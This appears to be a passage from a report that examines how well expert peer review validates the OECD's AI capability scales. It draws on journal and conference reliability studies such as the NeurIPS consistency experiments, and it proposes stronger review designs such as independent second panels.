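Experts in small fields also tend to know each other. Ryota Kanai, one of the developers, had co-written *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* with Schwitzgebel and Matthias Michel, both listed as reviewers and advisers. The paper had 19 authors, so this is a fairly weak connection, but excluding everyone with such connections might make it hard to find specialists.

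### What reviewers can check

A careful reviewer of the Vision scale could check whether its list of 32 component capabilities leaves anything out, and whether a phrase such as "some variation in lighting" is clear enough for two people to apply it the same way. The reviewer could also question whether ChatGPT's answers belong in the evidence and whether the sample of 120 applications supports a rating of 3.

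But someone would have to run a level 3 system in a particular warehouse, not just read the scale, to find out whether it can recognise damaged parcels there. The OECD describes its review under the heading "Validating the indicators", but a review, like the panel's own judgements, mainly provides evidence about content.

Reviewers also agree more about some questions than others. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered the same set of questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partially 72% of the time on a manuscript's flow and structure, but only 53% of the time on whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described. The most important question about a mapping, whether the evidence supports the level, is closest to the one about data and conclusions, so reviewers may disagree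 about it most.

### Would other reviewers have agreed?

Most of the evidence on the reliability of peer review comes from journals, conferences and research funders. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on. The average kappa was 0.17, which is only slightly better than chance. Agreement tended to be lower in larger studies, so the true figures may be lower.

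Averaging several reviews makes the result more reliable. If one review has a reliability of ρ, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.34, the combined reliability of three reviewers is 0.61, and it takes six to pass 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The OECD had 25 reviewers for nine scales, and some of them judged the framework as a whole. If each of the others reviewed one scale, there were fewer than three per scale on average. These reviewers commented on scales rather than scoring manuscripts, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much their conclusions depended on which reviewers were chosen.

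Some researchers think the usual statistics make peer review look worse than it is. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used an alternative to Cohen's kappa, which can be low when most answers are the same. It found substantial agreement on which manuscripts to accept, but not on which to reject. However, the reviewers' recommendations were unrelated to how often other researchers later cited the articles, so their agreement did not show that they could predict influence.

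Better selection of reviewers might not improve agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability was moderate, at 0.50 to 0.65 depending on the funder. Stable differences between reviewers, such as a tendency to be unusually strict, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to improve agreement only a little.

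### Two committees, one set of papers

Running a review twice with different reviewers is the most direct way to find out how much the result depends on them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this with about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

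| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They disagreed most about which papers were best. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

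Discussion did little to bring the committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers talked. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. So even when a panel's members agree after discussion, a second panel might not agree with them.

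The committees agreed even less about ethics concerns. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance (23 × 22 / 882). Still, each committee either missed most of the problems the other flagged or did not think them serious enough to report. A second group of 25 experts might likewise have raised many objections to the OECD's scales that the first group did not.

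Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to subjective opinion. They divided each score into the quality that all reviewers perceived in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed strictness, opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They do not consider this entirely bad, because reviewers who err in different ways are less likely to reject the same kind of paper every time.

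Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether high scores predicted later influence. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers may explain part of this difference, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that passing peer review is better evidence that a mapping has no obvious flaws than that its ratings are right.

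Conference committees must accept or reject each paper, and the decision is hardest near the cut-off. Most comments on a scale don't involve a cut-off, but choosing between level 2 and level 3 does. For example, GPT-4o was at the lower edge of level 3 in Language, so another group of experts could quite easily have put it at level 2.

### Other ways to review expert judgements

Psychologists already have systems for reviewing tests. The Buros Center for Testing publishes signed reviews of commercial tests in its Mental Measurements Yearbook. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) has reviewers rate a test's norms, reliability and validity separately on a standard form. Separate ratings prevent a clear description from making up for missing data. On a similar form, the OECD's Creativity scale, which relies on example systems, might get good marks for its definitions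 but poor marks for its evidence.

The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments. In the Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders emphasise its expert input and its backing by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. This backing shows that governments accept the report as a common reference and may make them more willing to act on it, but it does not test individual findings.

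The leaders of the Safety Report also found annual publication too slow and began issuing updates in between. The OECD has a similar problem with its ratings. It plans to have its own network of AI researchers and psychologists check each update, and its expert group will help decide which submitted benchmarks are suitable evidence. This is probably faster than organising a new outside review, but it gives people who already know the project more influence over the results.

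### A stronger design

A panel could make its work easier to check by publishing every expert's rating of every item, anonymously if necessary. For the OECD, the items could be the roughly 20 types of language task or the 120 vision applications. Readers could then see whether a level 3 rating was unanimous or decided by a narrow majority.

Outsiders could also use these ratings to estimate how much another panel would have differed. *The Review Lottery* (2026) did this for ICLR, another machine learning conference, by simulating two committees from ordinary reviews. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matched the result of the NeurIPS experiment.

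Experts should also record how firm their ratings are. At NeurIPS in 2021, the researchers who recommended decisions noted whether a paper could move up or down a category. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these borderline cases as disagreements, the share of inconsistent decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. An OECD expert could write "level 3, but could be level 2". Finer ratings may also help. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites research in which scales with two to four points performed relatively poorly. All of the OECD's current ratings are 2 or 3, so half-levels would show differences that the published ratings don't show.

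If experts still disagree after discussion, the panel should publish the minority's reasons along with the rating. An expert who disagrees with the Creativity rating might argue that AlphaZero's surprising strategies aren't evidence of creativity in writing or art. An employer who wants software to write advertising copy would find this objection more useful than the rating.

Reviewers could sign their reports, and the developers could publish a reply to each criticism. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) proposes signed reviews for scientific papers. In the OECD's case, readers could then see which of the 33 people were reviewers, what they objected to and what changed as a result. Some reviewers may hold back if they have to criticise colleagues in public, so organisers could let them choose whether to sign and publish all the reports either way.

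Hiding the developers' names until the reviewers have finished would also help. *Publishing Without Journals* describes an experiment at a 2017 conference in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than other reviewers did. In a small field, however, reviewers may guess who wrote a scale.

A second panel that repeats the mapping without knowing the first panel's ratings would be the most informative addition. The OECD could model its next update on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, whose organisers recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each selected paper, divided them at random into two committees, and did not tell them about the experiment. Experts may remember the 2024 ratings, but they still would not know how the other panel had rated newer systems.

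*Decision System Engineering* (2026) predicts from the single-review reliability of 0.34 that two panels of three or four people will correlate at 0.61 to 0.67, somewhat above the 0.55 to 0.59 in the NeurIPS experiments. By the same formula, two panels of ten should correlate at 0.84. If the OECD's panels agreed much less than that, its levels would be harder to apply consistently than the criteria for judging a manuscript.

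Comparing only the nine final ratings would not be enough. If two panels tossed coins to choose between level 2 and level 3, they would agree on at least seven of the nine scales 9% of the time:

(36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 9.0%.

The panels should therefore rate the underlying items too. Coin tosses would almost never produce agreement on a similar share of 120 vision applications.

If two panels get the same benchmark results and disagree, the level descriptions are probably unclear. If they agree on the same results but disagree when each panel gathers its own, the ratings depend on the choice of evidence. A panel recruited by an independent organisation would be a stricter test than a random half of the OECD's network, whose members may share a bias that makes them agree.

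Two independent panels can still make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. To guard against this, each panel could write down what its ratings predict, such as which of 50 new tasks a level 3 vision system should be able to do. Researchers could then run the systems on those tasks and see which panel's predictions were closer.
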